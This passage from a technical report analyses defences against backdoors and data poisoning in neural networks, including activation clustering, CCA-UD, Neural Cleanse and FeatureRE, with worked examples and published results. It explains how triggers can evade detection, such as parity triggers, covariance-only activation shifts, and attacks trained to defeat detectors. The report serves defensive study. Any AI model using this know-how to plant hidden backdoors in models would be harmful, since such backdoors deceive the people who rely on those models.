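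Activation clustering also works only if two clusters are enough. The division between poisoned and clean examples must be larger than any natural division within the class, and the two groups must have different centres. Having different centres is a stricter requirement than occupying different places, because even with two neurons, the groups can be in different places and still have the same averages. Guo and colleagues describe a later method by Xiang and others that replaces k-means with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and chooses the number of clusters from the data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) reports failures under several simultaneous attacks for every defence it tested, including activation clustering.

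Finally, at least the size and silhouette rules require poisoned examples to be the minority in their class. The retraining rule instead requires them to have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. A new network would probably give these images their dataset label, so the rule would pass them as clean.

Activation clustering does not require poisoned examples to activate their own set of neurons, although it is often read that way. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses the method as one part of a larger defence, says that poisoned examples "activate a distinct set of neurons". This may happen, as it did with the three groups of neurons in Gu and colleagues' networks, but the algorithm only compares distances, and many small differences can add up to a large one. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that vary independently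 with a standard deviation of 1, and poison raises the average activation of each by 0.5. Each neuron's clean and poisoned distributions overlap by about 80%, so no neuron stands out. But the sum of all 100 is on average 50 higher for poisoned examples, with a standard deviation of only 10, so the two groups hardly overlap. Activation clustering could therefore find a backdoor that is spread over a whole layer, provided that the dimensionality reduction keeps a combination like this sum.

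The algorithm also sets no limit on trigger size, because it does not examine the input. In the film reviews, the trigger was text. A large trigger can change the activations in a way that happens to make them harder to cluster, but size by itself is not an obstacle, unlike in Neural Cleanse.

### How much poison there is

In Chen and colleagues' main tests, between 10% and 33% of the target class was poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024) tested a wider range in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* and compared activation clustering with their own replacement, CCA-UD. The table gives their results for digits with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. For activation clustering, they judged clusters by size. They set each method's threshold on clean images, aiming for 5% false alarms. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, where 0.5 is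 guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

| Poison in the target class | Activation clustering, AUC | Poison caught | CCA-UD, AUC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0% | 0.949 | 90.8% |
| 5.0% | 0.628 | 9.9% | 0.994 | 98.9% |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 39.5% | 0.999 | 99.9% |
| 13.4% | 0.958 | 79.2% | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 99.4% | 1.000 | 100% |
| 25.8% | 0.997 | 99.3% | 1.000 | 100% |
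| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0% | 1.000 | 100% |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0% | 1.000 | 100% |

Activation clustering fails at both ends of the table, for different reasons. With little poison, the clustering step fails because k-means handles clusters of very unequal size badly. Suppose the clean examples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centre of the poison lies 4 units from theirs. Cutting the clean examples in half lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by about 0.64. Splitting off a share $\alpha$ of poison lowers it by $16\,\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 1.44 for 10% poison but only 0.39 for 2.5%. With 2.5% poison, k-means therefore does better by cutting the clean examples in half. This produces two clusters of equal size, so the size rule classifies the class as clean.

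At 35.9% poison, the clusters are nearly perfect and only the size rule fails, accepting both clusters because both are larger than the threshold. At 55%, the poison is the majority, so the rule flags the clean examples as poison. Guo and colleagues did not test retraining, which might correct the result at 35.9%. It is less likely to help at 55%. If the defender removes the clean minority, every remaining training image with the target label has the trigger, and the new network may misclassify the clean ones.

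The result at 9.6% is much worse than Chen and colleagues' near-perfect one at 10%, although both used digits. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues took the poison for each target from a single digit, so it formed one compact group, while Guo and colleagues took it from all the other digits. The networks and clustering details also differed.

Trigger size made almost no difference. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with a brightness ramp across the whole image. Averaged over all poisoning rates, the AUC of activation clustering was 0.733, compared with 0.728 for the small square.

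These percentages are shares of one class, and a small share of the dataset can be a large share of a class. If poison makes up a share $p$ of the dataset and the target class originally made up $q$, poison makes up $p/(q+p)$ of the target class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes. Poisoning 1%, 5% and 10% of the dataset means poisoning 9%, 33% and 50% of the target class. Using a rule that flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of its class, activation clustering caught 91.6%, 96.0% and 0% of the poison. At the highest rate it flagged none of the 50,000 images, while the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. Tamang did not check whether the clusters had separated the poison before the rule discarded them.

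In the same study, activation clustering raised false alarms on CIFAR-10 without any poison. It flagged 1,731 images in one training run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three, though the runs differed only in their random starting point. Tamang suspects that natural subgroups within a class caused the false alarms, a problem that Chen and colleagues' test with merged digits had not revealed.

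### Replacing the size rule

CCA-UD changes both the clustering and the test for poison. It reduces each example's activations to two numbers using UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then clusters the points with DBSCAN, which treats any dense region as a cluster. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data and can find a small group next to a large one.

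Next, CCA-UD checks what each cluster's activations do to other images. It takes the average activations of the cluster and subtracts the average for a few trusted clean examples with the same label:

$$\beta = \bar{r}_{\text{cluster}} - \bar{r}_{\text{clean}}$$

$\beta$ should be small for a clean cluster and should contain the trigger's contribution to the activations for a poisoned one. CCA-UD adds $\beta$ to the activations of clean images from all other classes and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspect label. If the share is above a threshold, CCA-UD marks the whole cluster as poison. The test doesn't use the size of the cluster, so the method still works when poison is the majority.

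CCA-UD also did better than activation clustering on other data. For traffic signs with a wave pattern over the whole image, its average AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.897 for activation clustering. For pictures of clothes in a clean-label attack, the averages were 0.997 and 0.900. On CIFAR-10, CCA-UD's average AUC was close to 1 for every attack tested, including a source-specific one.

To achieve this improvement, CCA-UD needs clean examples of every class, which activation clustering was designed to do without. It also relies on one fixed shift in the activations pushing images from many classes to the target label, much as Neural Cleanse relies on one fixed change to the input.

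### Are backdoors easier to learn?

*FLARE* (2024) questions the assumption, shared by many methods for cleaning training sets, that a network learns the link between trigger and target label more easily than it learns ordinary features. Anti-backdoor learning, for this reason, removes the examples on which the network does unusually well after a few passes over the data. The assumption is plausible when there is a single target label, because the network only has to detect the trigger.

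In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the original class. For example, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. The network has to recognise both the digit and the trigger, so there is little reason to expect the backdoor to be easier than the ordinary task. *FLARE* argues that the assumption fails especially for these attacks and for untargeted ones, where the trigger only has to cause some wrong answer.

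Activation clustering does not depend on how quickly a network learns the backdoor. But *FLARE* also finds that the layer that best separates clean from poisoned examples varies from attack to attack, which contradicts the first premise. *FLARE*'s method therefore collects unusual activations from all the hidden layers, searches for the combination that best separates the examples, and divides the whole dataset into two clusters instead of clustering each label separately. *FLARE* reports that this method was effective against 22 attacks, including all-to-all attacks, untargeted attacks and attacks with a single target label.

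Activation clustering can still detect an all-to-all attack. Chen and colleagues' digit attack had this pattern, and the clusters separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly.

The choice of layer may matter less with a different reduction. Guo and colleagues report that after UMAP they could distinguish poisoned from clean examples well in every layer, and that CCA-UD performed about equally well whichever layer they used. So when activation clustering misses poison, the cause may be its reduction to ten weighted sums rather than its use of the last layer. But Guo and colleagues tested only attacks with a fixed target label, so their results do not establish whether this holds for all-to-all attacks.

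## What "high-order" means, worked through on small examples

In this report, a "high-order backdoor" is a backdoor of order two or more, which means at least two features must act together to produce its effect. The term is not an established one. The features can be pixels, stickers, words or the class of the input, and the order depends on which are chosen. A backdoor that responds only to a complete 4-by-4-pixel sticker has order one if the features are stickers and order sixteen if they are pixels.

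### Subtracting the effects of the parts

Let $v(S)$ be the network's average score for the target label over clean images when someone sets the features in group $S$ to the trigger's values and leaves the rest of each image alone. The joint effect of the group is what remains after subtracting the starting score and the joint effects of all its smaller groups:

$$I(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq S} I(R)$$

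For a single feature this is simply the change in the score. For two features it works out as

$$I(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

This pattern of adding and subtracting is called inclusion-exclusion, and game theorists call the result a Harsanyi dividend or Harsanyi interaction. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) interprets each interaction as an AND relationship between the variables in the group, and notes that the interactions add up to the full change in the network's output. The order of a backdoor is the size of the smallest group whose joint effect is clearly different from zero.

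The examples here are five invented rules with two features each. In the first three, the features are stickers that never appear in clean images. In the last two, they are pixels, each white in half of the clean images, independently of the other. An AND rule gives one point if both stickers are present or both pixels are white, and an XOR rule gives one point if exactly one is. For the XOR of two pixels, the trigger makes one white and the other black.

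| Rule | Neither set | One set | Both set | Effect of each alone | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, half a point each | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stickers, AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stickers, XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Pixels, AND | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pixels, XOR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The order of a trigger depends on both its rule and what clean images look like. With two stickers, AND has order two because both are needed, while XOR has order one because either sticker works alone. With two pixels that vary randomly across clean images, AND has order one because setting one pixel already makes the rule more likely to be satisfied. XOR has order two because setting one pixel doesn't change that likelihood while the other is still random.

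The order of a backdoor also depends on which output one measures. Suppose the target label starts 6 points behind the only other label, and each of two stickers adds 4 points. The stickers' effects on the score add up, so their joint effect on it is zero. But the probability of the target label is 0.2% without stickers, 12% with one and 88% with both, which makes the joint effect on the probability 0.64. The predicted label changes only when both stickers are present. Measuring the order on the scores avoids counting every threshold as a joint effect.

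Some papers use "order" differently. *Technical Note* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for two variables but averages it over contexts, which are sets of other variables that are also present. There, "order" is the number of variables in the context. For two eyes in a picture of a face, it measures how much of the rest of the face is visible. An interaction between two variables with nothing else present therefore has order zero in that paper and order two here. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) connects this averaged interaction mathematically with the Harsanyi dividend.

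### Individual and joint influence in a graph

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang et al., 2026) applies the Harsanyi dividend to backdoors in graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, partly from information about neighbouring nodes. The trigger is a few extra nodes that the attacker attaches to a victim node.

Yang and colleagues divide the trigger's influence on the victim's scores into two parts. External influence is the sum of the individual trigger nodes' effects, and internal correlation is the sum of all joint effects of two or more nodes. They prove that if the trigger's total influence is at least $\Theta$, one of the two parts must be at least $\Theta/2$. If both were less than $\Theta/2$, their sum would be less than $\Theta$.

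The same argument would work for pixels or words. But it only shows that one part or the other contains the influence, and a defender still has to measure it. A part can also be zero because its terms cancel. If one trigger node raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the external influence is zero even though both nodes have a clear effect.

Yang and colleagues also construct a trigger that affects the victim only when all its nodes are present. In a version with three nodes, one node is attached to the victim. That node counts how many trigger nodes are present, subtracts two, and passes on the result if it is positive. The victim receives 1 when all three nodes are present and nothing when any is missing, so the backdoor has order three.

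Calculating every joint effect of $m$ known trigger nodes takes $2^m$ runs of the network, and a defender does not know which nodes are in the trigger. The researchers use two substitutes. For external influence, they mask one node at a time and measure how much its neighbours' predictions change. For internal correlation, they measure how well a separate network can reconstruct a node from its surroundings. They compared both with exact calculations for 1,000 three-node triggers and comparable harmless groups of nodes, and found rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.61.

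With these substitutes, the defence lowered the average attack success rate to 0.55%. However, the second substitute measures whether nodes predict each other, not whether they act jointly on the classifier. Trigger nodes often do both, but a joint trigger made of unrelated parts might get a low score.

### Two neurons that hide the poison

Order can also describe how poisoning changes the activations. A change in the average activation of individual neurons has order one, even if it is spread over many neurons. If the averages stay the same and only the way pairs of neurons activate together changes, the difference has order two.

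Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, and 10% of the examples with the target label are poisoned. Half of the clean examples have activations (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1). Half of the poisoned examples have (0, 1) and the other half (1, 0). Each neuron is active in half of the examples in each group, so both groups have the same average, (0.5, 0.5). Neither neuron alone provides any information about which examples are poisoned, but the two together identify every poisoned example, because only in those do the two activations differ.

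Activation clustering would fail here. Before any split, the average squared distance to the centre is 0.5. Separating the poisoned examples from the clean ones leaves it at 0.5, because both clusters have the same centre. The lowest average, 0.09, comes from putting examples with a 0 for the first neuron in one cluster and those with a 1 in the other. (Splitting by the second neuron gives the same average.) Each cluster then contains half of the class, and 10% of each is poisoned.

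The result stays the same if the two activations are first converted into uncorrelated numbers with equal variance, a usual step in independent component analysis. None of the three rules for judging the clusters helps either:

- The size rule accepts the class, because an even split is what Chen and colleagues observed in clean classes.
- The silhouette score is about 0.85, far above the suggested threshold, but it would be 1 without any poison. The rule would flag the class either way and could not say which half to remove.
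- For retraining, even if the new network labels all the poisoned examples by their original class, there are nine clean examples for each of them. The score is at least 9, and only a score below 1 indicates poison.

The two groups still differ in the covariance of the two neurons, which measures whether they tend to be active together. It is +0.25 for clean examples and −0.25 for poisoned ones. Subtracting 0.5 from each activation and multiplying the results gives the same two values for individual examples, so this product separates the groups perfectly. Beatrix, a later defence, uses second-order statistics of this kind. K-means would also separate the groups if it used four clusters instead of two.

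Neural Cleanse's pruning would have a similar problem, because it ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between clean and triggered images. If those images produced the same four patterns, the difference would be zero for both neurons. This would not affect detection, which does not use the activations.

This arrangement is possible in principle, but ordinary training gives a network no obvious reason to produce it.

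### A small trigger that the search cannot find

An example for trigger inversion uses ten pixels that are black or white at random in clean images. Black counts as −1 and white as 1, and the score for the target label is the product of the ten values. Under this parity rule, the score is 1 if the number of black pixels is even and −1 if it is odd, so changing any one pixel reverses its sign.

Making all ten pixels white works on every image. This trigger has size 10, which is smaller than the 4-by-4 white square that Neural Cleanse found easily. But making only nine of them white achieves nothing, since the tenth still decides the result, and half of the images get the target label just as before. The order is therefore ten. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ groups of ten pixels, and only one of them works. (As a backdoor the rule would be useless, because half of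 all clean images satisfy it by chance. It serves only to isolate the search problem.)

Neural Cleanse does not try groups one by one, because its mask can take values between 0 and 1. Suppose the pattern is white and the mask has values $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$ at the ten pixels. Each altered pixel then has an average value of $m_i$ over the clean images. Since the pixels are independent, the average score is

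$$m_1 \, m_2 \cdots m_{10}$$

The gain from raising one mask value is the product of the other nine. This is about 0.002 when all ten are at 0.5, and zero when the mask is empty. The penalty on the trigger's size pushes every mask value down at a constant rate, so unless the penalty is very weak, the search will shrink the mask at these pixels before it detects their combined effect.

An AND rule gives the search a more useful signal. If black is 0 and white is 1, and the score is again the product, each altered pixel has an average value of $(1+m_i)/2$. With all mask values at 0.5, the gain from raising one of them is about 0.04. With an empty mask, the gain is still about 0.001, and it is always in the right direction.

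These figures apply to exact products. Two networks can agree on every black-and-white image and still respond differently to grey pixels, so the search might be easier or harder on a real network that computes a parity.

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor for two reasons. Either no unusually small change produces the target label, in which case a better search would not help, or such a change exists and gradient descent does not find it. A researcher who knows the attacker's trigger can sometimes tell which happened. If the trigger is much smaller than the changes recovered for other labels, the search has failed. If the trigger is large, like the squares of more than 14 by 14 pixels that Wang and colleagues tested, a smaller change that works might still exist even if the search finds none. Whether any efficient search could find a hidden trigger is a separate question about computational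 hardness.

### Joint conditions that are easy to detect

A backdoor can be high-order in the input without being hard to find. A white square is also a combination of pixels, and a single white pixel in the corner would probably not set off the backdoor. Yet gradient descent found the squares in all of Wang and colleagues' *BadNets* networks, and it also found squares of random colours.

One reason is that these networks did not learn to require the complete square. The recovered triggers were smaller than the originals and still worked on more than 97.5% of images. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the search then removes redundant pixels. If part of a square raises the score somewhat, the search can add the rest step by step, which it cannot do with the parity rule.

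A joint condition in the input can also become a simple signal inside the network. In Yang and colleagues' example with three nodes, the attached node passes on a positive number only when the whole trigger is present. That number alone is enough to detect the trigger, so a condition of order three in the input has order one in the activations.

There is some evidence of such signals in language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a backdoored model with 8 billion parameters in which a trigger text changes the language of the output. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many separate features. Individual features often distinguished inputs with the trigger from control inputs almost perfectly. But changing some of the features that detected the trigger had no useful effect on the output, so a feature that detects the trigger well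 may be a poor target for pruning. Each feature also combines many activations, so a single neuron might not show the trigger as clearly.

### Parities are hard to learn

An attacker who can only poison the training data depends on the victim's training algorithm to learn the backdoor, which is a serious obstacle when the backdoor is a parity over many inputs.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the standard argument. It concerns algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, which includes gradient descent if the gradients are not precise enough. To learn a parity over an unknown set of $k$ out of $n$ inputs, such an algorithm needs a number of averages $T$ and an error $\tau$ that satisfy

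$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \ge \Omega(n^k)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". This is hardly better than trying every set. With 1,024 pixels, $n^k$ is about one million for two pixels and $10^{30}$ for ten.

This argument shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but an attacker only needs to know whether one particular parity is learnable. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step. They proved that for any fixed parity over a large enough set $S$ of inputs, training almost never gets close to a solution, even though such a network can compute the parity exactly with only $|S|+1$ hidden neurons.

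This happens because the parity is almost uncorrelated with a typical neuron's activity. For random weights, the average squared correlation is less than $6e^{-|S|/4}$, which is about 0.0003 for 40 inputs. This makes the gradients so small that the weights move almost at random. However, the theorem formally covers only very large parities. With 100 hidden neurons, 10,000 inputs, initial weights with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 training steps, its conditions require a parity over about 1,770 inputs.

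*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines where training gets stuck in tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs along the branches of a tree and can compute parities. It proves that from any solution that is not optimal, there is a path to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. But the loss is extremely flat around a half-learned parity. For $n$ inputs, a small step of length $\epsilon$ can lower it by at most on the order of $\epsilon^{n/2}$. The search for ten pixels has much the same problem near an empty mask.

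In practice, networks can learn small parities. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained networks on random strings of bits, where the label was the parity of half the bits. An ordinary multilayer network reliably learned a parity over 8 of 16 bits with 8,000 examples, and learned one over 11 of 22 with 80,000. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also learned 8 of 16. On 9 of 18 bits with 80,000 examples, its training accuracy was still close to chance, at 50.6%, after 10,000 steps, but reached 100% when it was trained for 100,000.

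The task became harder when Paren added five simple features that each predicted the label 60% of the time, alongside a parity that always predicted it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network struggled to use the parity in most of these tests once it covered 5 of 10 bits. Poisoned training data also contains many features that are easier to learn than a parity.

The details of training matter too. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that gradient descent can efficiently learn parities of a fixed size, but fails when both the number of inputs in the parity and the number left out grow. It can learn a parity over all the inputs if the starting weights have equal size and random signs, but not if enough Gaussian noise is added to those weights.

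These results only partly limit data poisoning. They don't rule out an AND of two stickers, which has low order and isn't a parity. Most also assume that every combination of input values is equally common, but an attacker chooses what the poisoned examples look like, and Paren cites earlier work in which networks learned parities from less uniform data.

An attacker who supplies a finished network is in a stronger position than one who only poisons training data, because the weights don't have to come from ordinary training. Very high-order backdoors are therefore a greater concern for someone who buys a network and inspects it with Neural Cleanse than for someone who trains one on untrusted data and uses activation clustering.

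### Size, spread and order compared

A small, simple trigger can still cause problems for activation clustering. Guo and colleagues report that with a single-pixel trigger in CIFAR-10 images, the activations of clean and poisoned examples are not well separated. The table compares this case with others. "Tested" refers to published results, and "expected" means the outcome follows from how the method works or from the invented examples.

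| Backdoor | Size and spread | Order in the input | Order in the activations | Neural Cleanse detection | Neural Cleanse pruning | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, 4 by 4 pixels | Small, compact | One sticker, or several pixels | One | Succeeds (tested) | Succeeds in the right layer (tested) | Succeeds with a similar corner pattern (tested) |
| White square, over 14 by 14 pixels, on traffic signs | Large, compact | One sticker, or several pixels | Not measured | Fails (tested) | Has no reliable trigger to work with (expected) | Size is no obstacle (expected) |
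| Brightness ramp on digits | Large, spread out | Not measured | Not measured | Fails if no small change has the same effect (expected) | Depends on the recovered trigger (expected) | About as good as with a small square (tested) |
| Single pixel on CIFAR-10 | Very small | One | Not measured | Succeeds if the search finds the pixel (expected) | Depends on the layer (expected) | Poor separation (tested) |
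| Sticker that works only on stop signs | Small, compact | Two: sticker and class | Not measured | May fail unless it searches pairs of classes (expected) | Needs the trigger from that search (expected) | Succeeds (tested) |
| Parity over ten pixels | Small, any spread | Ten | Depends on the network | Fails, as the search gets almost no signal (expected) | Has no trigger to work with (expected) | Depends on the activations (expected) |
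| Two neurons with equal averages | Any | Any | Two | Not affected (expected) | Fails to rank the neurons (expected) | Fails (expected) |
| Small shift in each of 100 neurons | Any | Any | One | Not affected (expected) | Must remove much of the layer (expected) | Succeeds if the reduction keeps the shift (expected) |

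## Experiments that change the trigger's size, shape and spread

Several research groups have tested Neural Cleanse on triggers other than the white square its inventors mostly used. Most of these tests date from 2020 to 2023 and use image classifiers that were standard at the time.

### Sunglasses, lipstick and a photo filter

In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) built nine backdoored networks and tried five defences on them. They argue that Neural Cleanse assumes a small, contiguous trigger. Their main counterexample is a face-recognition network whose trigger, a pair of sunglasses, worked on 99.98% of faces. The patterns Neural Cleanse recovered from this network had little in common with the sunglasses in size, shape or colour.

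The researchers then used the recovered trigger for unlearning. The attack success rate fell to 38.09%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 97.89% to 95.74%. They counted a repair as successful only if it brought the attack success rate below 20%, so this one failed, even though they had given Neural Cleanse the target label, which a real defender would not know. The table gives the results for this network and six others.

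| Trigger | Task | Attack success before | After unlearning | Target label supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-it note | Traffic signs | 99.8% | 12.4% | No |
| "Gotham" photo filter | Traffic signs | 90.1% | 29.0% | No |
| Fixed noise, labels unchanged | Digits | 100% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Lipstick | Faces | 91.5% | 28.4% | Yes |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 99.98% | 38.1% | Yes |
| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, one target | Faces | 92.2%, 92.2%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 8.7% | Yes |
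| Lipstick, eyebrows or sunglasses, three targets | Faces | 91.5%, 91.4%, 100% | 30.8%, 0%, 95.7% | Yes |

Trigger size does not explain these differences well. The photo filter changes the whole image, yet unlearning worked better on it than on the sunglasses, and without the label. Lipstick covers much less of a face than sunglasses do, but unlearning failed on it too. The sunglasses appear in three of the networks, and their success rate after unlearning was 8.7%, 38.1% or 95.7%, depending on what else the network had learned. In its inventors' earlier tests, Neural Cleanse also detected squares covering up to 39% of the image on the same face dataset, and sunglasses would normally cover less than that.

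The recovered trigger still helped weaken the backdoor. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, left the sunglasses working on 95.97% of faces. Most of the drop to 38.09% therefore probably came from the recovered trigger rather than from retraining itself. Another inversion method, given the trigger's location and size, reduced the success rate to 1.88%, but accuracy fell to 77.64%.

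### Eight attacks with triggers of the same size

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. The final version, from 2022, includes eight attacks, 14 defences and several image datasets. To test Neural Cleanse, they gave every attack an opaque trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, so its size was always 9, and averaged the results over ten networks per attack.

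| Attack | Anomaly index of the target label | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 3.08 | 5.0 |
| Trojan Attack, with a trigger designed for particular neurons | 2.69 | 4.7 |
| Clean and triggered activations trained to look alike | 2.67 | 5.8 |
| Pattern taken from the reflection of another image | 2.48 | 2.6 |
| Trigger in a random position | 2.44 | 3.5 |
| Latent backdoor | 2.12 | 7.5 |
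| Trigger and network optimised together | 1.66 | 8.6 |
| Separate module that recognises the trigger | 0.04 | 35.2 |

With the attacker's trigger size held constant, the anomaly index still ranged from far above the threshold of 2 to almost zero. The three attacks with the largest recovered triggers had the three lowest indices, as expected, since the method uses only the recovered size. Training the network to respond to a trigger in any position did not prevent detection, because the search only has to find a trigger that works in a fixed position, and this one does.

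Pang and colleagues also varied the trigger's size and transparency, but here they mainly measured how well the attacks worked. Enlarging a faint square from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels raised the success rate of most attacks by less than 10%. Transparency had a larger effect, and most attacks became much less successful once the trigger was more than 60% transparent.

Transparency affects both a trigger's size and its strength, which is how much it changes the pixel values. A 3 by 3 pixel square that is 80% transparent has a size of 1.8 by Neural Cleanse's measure, because each of its nine mask values is 0.2. But strength also depends on the pattern. An opaque 3 by 3 square that differs from the background by 10 brightness levels has the same size as one that differs by 200. An attacker can therefore make a trigger stronger without making it larger, so a result about strength does not necessarily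 hold for size.

The most direct test of spread compared nine adjacent pixels with nine pixels scattered at random. Scattering them raised the success rate of *BadNets* from 72.4% to 97.6% and helped two of the other four attacks. Pang and colleagues suggest that attackers have more triggers to choose from when the shape doesn't have to be compact. A scattered trigger can therefore be easier for a network to learn, but this comparison does not show whether it is harder for Neural Cleanse to find.

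An early draft of *TROJANZOO*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, plots the anomaly index for square triggers of 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels but doesn't list the values. The larger square covers 3.5% of a 32-by-32 image, well below the sizes at which Neural Cleanse began to fail in its inventors' tests.

The draft also tests unlearning. By Neural Cleanse's measure, unlearning removed the backdoor completely. The researchers then inspected the same network with ABS, a defence that stimulates individual neurons and looks for ones that push the output towards a single label. Before unlearning, ABS found a small, effective trigger only for the real target label. Afterwards, it found one for each of the ten labels, all with success rates above 90%. Unlearning with the attacker's original trigger gave much the same result, so inaccurate trigger recovery was not the cause. The new triggers resemble the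 "ghost" backdoors that exist in untampered networks, but unlearning made them much easier to find.

### More than 10,000 networks with small squares

Abad and colleagues published a study in 2023 on how a trigger's properties affect a backdoor attack. They trained more than 10,000 backdoored networks, using three datasets and four pretrained architectures. The triggers were mostly black, white or green squares in one of five positions.

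The trigger's size affected the attack success rate more than the share of poisoned examples did. In one case, widening the square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to over 90%. The best position depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, the attack worked well only with the square in the middle, while on digits and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle.

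These results provide little evidence about the large triggers that challenge Neural Cleanse. The largest trigger the researchers tested was a square 8% as wide as the image, which covers only 0.64% of its area. They also ran Neural Cleanse only on the most successful version of each attack on CIFAR-10, so the study does not show how detection changes with the trigger's size or position.

For the square, Neural Cleanse flagged three of the four networks and found the right target label in two. Abad and colleagues also tested two triggers that cover the whole image. WaNet bends the image slightly, and SSBA adds a faint pattern that differs from image to image. Neural Cleanse flagged five of the eight networks with these triggers, but it gave the wrong label for WaNet and more than one label for SSBA.

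Neural Cleanse sometimes flagged networks with whole-image triggers and sometimes missed networks with a small square trigger. The five flagged networks are weak evidence of detection, however, because Abad and colleagues do not report how often Neural Cleanse flagged clean networks in this setting, and a flag on the wrong label may be a false alarm. The whole-image attacks also worked less well, with success rates of at most 59% for WaNet and 90% for SSBA, compared with 99% for the square.

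### Triggers without a small mask

A blended trigger mixes a fixed picture into the entire image. Like the uniform tint in the earlier examples, it fits Neural Cleanse's formula, but only with a large mask.

A fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce a warp exactly. Suppose the warp replaces one pixel with its right-hand neighbour. If the pixel has brightness 100 in two images, but its neighbour has brightness 120 in the first and 60 in the second, the warp changes the pixel to 120 in the first image and 60 in the second. A fixed mask and pattern would change it to the same value in both.

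Neural Cleanse's mask also cannot reproduce some style changes because they increase the difference between two images at a pixel. A mask value of $m$ multiplies that difference by $1-m$, which can only shrink it or leave it unchanged. A filter that raises contrast might turn brightness values of 100 and 110 into 98 and 110, increasing the difference from 10 to 12.

Neural Cleanse can still find such a backdoor if a small patch also happens to set it off. The "Gotham" filter in Veldanda and Garg's tests may be an example, since the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered helped reduce the attack's success rate from 90.1% to 29.0%.

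### Searching among activations

FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues at Rutgers University developed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moves the mask from the pixels to the activations. It splits the network at the last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image $x$ into activations $a(x)$, and the second part, $B$, turns those into an answer. The search solves

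$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \sum_{x} \ell\Big(t,\; B\big((1-m)\,a(x) + m\,q\big)\Big)$$

where $t$ is the suspected target label and $m$ now selects neurons. $F$ is a small neural network that alters images, and $q$ contains the average activations that the altered images produce. The search thus looks for a way of altering images and a group of neurons whose resulting values are enough to produce the target label, whatever the other neurons do.

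Three limits keep the search from finding arbitrary solutions. $F$ may change the images only slightly, the selected neurons must have nearly the same values for all altered images, and, by default, the mask may cover at most 5% of the activations. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the replaced activations produce the target label more than 80% of the time. It does not compare labels with one another, so it can work even if most of them have backdoors.

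Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on CIFAR-10 with 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks per attack. They compared it with TABOR, an extension of Neural Cleanse, but not with Neural Cleanse itself. TABOR classified 93% of the networks correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 50–55% when it was a photo filter, a warp or a pattern that varied by image. Guessing would give 50%. FeatureRE classified 98% correctly for patches and 93–95% for the other triggers, and it averaged 93% across all the datasets in the comparison.

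Reversing the sign of the selected neurons' activations also repaired the network, lowering the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% with almost no loss of accuracy. Both detection and repair needed only ten clean images per class.

FeatureRE instead assumes that a few neurons take nearly fixed values whenever the trigger is present, and that these values determine the prediction. The two-neuron example from the previous section would violate this assumption, because neither neuron has a fixed value on poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues also trained networks to break the assumption, and detection accuracy fell to 65%. The attack also lowered clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%.

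### Searching for the right transformation

Another method from the same group, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, describe, keeps the mask and pattern but first converts the image into a different form:

$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\,\phi(x) + m\,p\big)$$

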